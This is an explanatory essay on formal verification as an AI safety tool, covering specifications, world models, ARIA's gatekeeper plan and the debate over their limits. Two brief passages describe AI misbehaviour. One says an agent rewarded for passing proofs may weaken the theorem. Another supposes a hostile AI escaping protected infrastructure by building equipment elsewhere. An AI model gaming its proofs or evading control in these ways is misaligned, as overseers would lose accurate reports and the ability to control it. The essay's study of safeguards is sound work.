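seL4's proof took a small team of experts years. They would hardly have spent that time on a trivial theorem, and their reputations depended on the result. Other researchers then reviewed the work and built on it. Keles argues that when people heard "seL4 is a formally verified kernel", they relied on all this without noticing. An AI system can now prove something trivial about a program in an afternoon, and its owner can describe the program in the same words. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and wants people to stop using the phrase. They should name the property they proved and list what they trusted.

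Keles is nonetheless very optimistic about formal verification, and so are Tolmach and Klaus. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude model another of the company's programs in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to sixteen sets of corrections. Anyone could confirm each error in the program itself, so the errors were real even if the models were imperfect. The claim that no errors remain is much stronger, and proving it requires a correct model of the program.

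Tolmach and Klaus think the hard part is now choosing the specification and the model. Suppose several parts of a program share a queue of tasks. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, somebody has to decide whether tasks must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer may run out of memory, and what happens if two parts take a task at the same moment. Cade Metz makes a similar point in a New York Times article about companies that hope to verify the world's software with AI. Somebody first has to specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using it.

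Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this part of the work and so has an interest in making it seem difficult, but most of their evidence comes from other people's tests. In one, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another, language models wrote specifications for programs, some of which accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. Other language models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures. Newer models will probably do better, but even a more capable agent has an incentive to weaken the theorem if it is rewarded whenever its proof goes through.

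Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this difficulty because library developers had already written the fuzz tests, and "doesn't crash" means much the same for every program. That approach should extend to many more libraries. It helps less with the properties people most want from an AI agent, since nobody has a ready-made test for "never misleads a customer". Keles expects exact definitions to be harder to find the closer software comes to its users. A user interface, for example, can't have a short and complete specification the way a database can.

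Writing a specification can be worthwhile even before there is a program to verify. Category Labs began its model when the design for its fee checks existed only as a document. Within a few weeks, trying to prove that users could always pay their fees exposed an error in the design, before anyone had written the program.

### Adding a model of the world

A proof about a robot's program can establish which commands it sends to the motors. Whether those commands hurt anybody also depends on the motors, the floor and the people nearby. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people could control very powerful AI by relying on proofs throughout, including for the hardware. A chip, for example, might run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the owner's specification, as with proof-carrying code. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell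 and others gave the idea a more general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model.

McIlraith's bath robot makes a small example. The specification requires the water to be between 38 and 43 degrees Celsius when somebody gets in. Suppose the world model states that the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, that the water cools by at most half a degree per minute and never warms up, and that a person gets in within a minute of the robot's signal. The robot gives the signal only if the thermometer reads between 39 and 42. The verifier can then reason as follows:

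1. When the robot gives the signal, the water is really between 38.5 and 42.5 degrees.
2. In the next minute it cools by at most half a degree, so it stays between 38 and 42.5.
3. This is within the specified range.

The proof covers every bath that the model describes correctly. If somebody leaves the hot tap running, the water warms up and may scald the person, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification also has a gap, because the robot would meet it by never letting anyone into the bath. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for models that contain probabilities. The proof might then establish that the chance of an accident is below one in a million, but only if the model's probabilities are right.

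In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Under the plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications for particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would then check another AI system's proposed actions and allow only those with a sufficient guarantee. The gatekeeper resembles the car dealer's guard, but its rules would be about physical equipment rather than prices in a computer.

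Some people who work on formal methods for AI have since become wary of the word "guarantee". The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) changed its name in late 2025 to *Can we secure AI with formal methods*. Its writer still liked the 2024 proposal but found it too much like science fiction, and saw more value in easier and less controversial work. The writer also thought "guarantee" was a poor fit for security made up of many imperfect layers that cover each other's gaps. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic considered verification an important part of a portfolio of approaches but warned against claiming too much for it.

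### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in a 2024 post on LessWrong. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for the situations that matter. Even with such rules, nobody could measure something as complicated as a human body precisely enough to supply the starting conditions. Dickson also took the limited use of formal methods in industry as a sign of how hard they are.

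Omohundro replied in the comments that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, apart from extreme conditions such as those near black holes. Engineers have also built models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists are now writing such models in Lean. Omohundro's main answer was again that engineers can design systems to be verifiable.

The appeal to fundamental physics is weaker than it looks. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody derives how water freezes from the equations for its smallest particles. Engineers use approximations suited to one kind of problem, fill in measured values and add a generous safety margin. A proof about a bridge would start from those approximations, so it would be only as reliable as they are.

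We proved earlier that a weight with half a joule of energy, on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, never goes further than half a metre from its rest position. We assumed that the stiffness stays constant. If the spring is old and loses half its stiffness just as the weight passes through the middle, the energy is still half a joule, but the limit √(2E/s) rises to √(1/2), so the weight swings out to 0.71 metres. An engineer who expects this can use the spring's lowest possible stiffness in the proof, which then covers old springs as well. Omohundro's advice to design for proof works well here, because engineers can choose the spring, test it and replace it on time.

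### Two motors and a stranger's database

A further objection in the same discussion concerned other people's software. Its author, who liked the idea of proof-carrying code, accepted that somebody could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Here is such a program, with positive speeds for forwards and negative speeds for backwards:

```
drive(left, right):
    if left * right < 0:
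        return
    set_left(0)
    set_right(0)
    set_left(left)
    set_right(right)
```

Both motors are off at first. The property we want is that at no moment is one motor set to go forwards while the other is set to go backwards:

1. If `left` and `right` have opposite signs, their product is negative, so the program returns without touching the motors.
2. Otherwise it sets both motors to 0, one after the other. Setting either motor to 0 can't make them opposite.
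3. It then sets the left motor while the right one is at 0, so they still aren't opposite.
4. Finally it sets the right motor, and by line 1 the two speeds don't have opposite signs.

The property is therefore an invariant, and it holds however many times `drive` runs. The two lines that set the motors to 0 are needed because, without them, changing both motors from −50 to 50 would briefly leave the left at 50 and the right at −50.

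All four questions from the start of this section apply even here. With 32-bit numbers, the product of the speeds 50,000 and −50,000 wraps round to a positive number, so the specification should exclude speeds that large. The proof also assumes that `drive` finishes one call before the next begins, and that nothing else controls the motors. It covers only the motor settings, and a heavy wheel may go on turning backwards for a second after the program sets its motor to 0. To prove something about the wheels, we would have to add their braking time to the model and make the program wait.

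Suppose the program also sends requests to a database on somebody else's server. Each request is harmless on its own, such as looking up an order or changing an address. But that version of the database has an undiscovered fault, and some sequence of normal requests makes it destroy its data. Can we prove that our program never sends such a sequence?

We would first need a model of the database. A proof that uses the manual as the model would be easy but would miss the fault. According to the manual, no valid request destroys data, and the fault is a difference between the manual and the database. If we use the database's code, a proof may be possible, because the code has an exact meaning. We would then have to find the fault or prove that our requests avoid it, and do the same for every other system the program might contact, most of which we can't inspect. Banning the program from sending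 anything would meet the specification but make the program useless.

A more practical approach is for the owner of the database to try to prove that no sequence of requests destroys its data. The owner has the code, and one proof would cover every program that ever connects, including malicious ones. The person who raised the objection expected it to be much easier to prove that software resists attack than to prove that it threatens nothing else. When asked in the discussion whether it would be possible to prove that something like a human brain always acts safely, Omohundro described a similar aim, which was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. The work on the 123 libraries is a step in that direction, since a library that does not crash on any input under 64 megabytes is safe from some attacks by any program that sends it data.

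This doesn't work for things that people can't redesign. Somebody who wants to prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless faces a problem much like the stranger's database, but the human body has no manual or source code, and nobody can issue a corrected version. Proofs about a laboratory's equipment could still help, for instance by showing that a DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a list of known dangers, though the list would leave out any danger that biologists haven't yet recognised.

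It also leaves out AI systems that avoid the protected infrastructure. One participant suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment underground or in space, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. The designs Omohundro had in mind would need every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and the years before that infrastructure existed would be the most dangerous.
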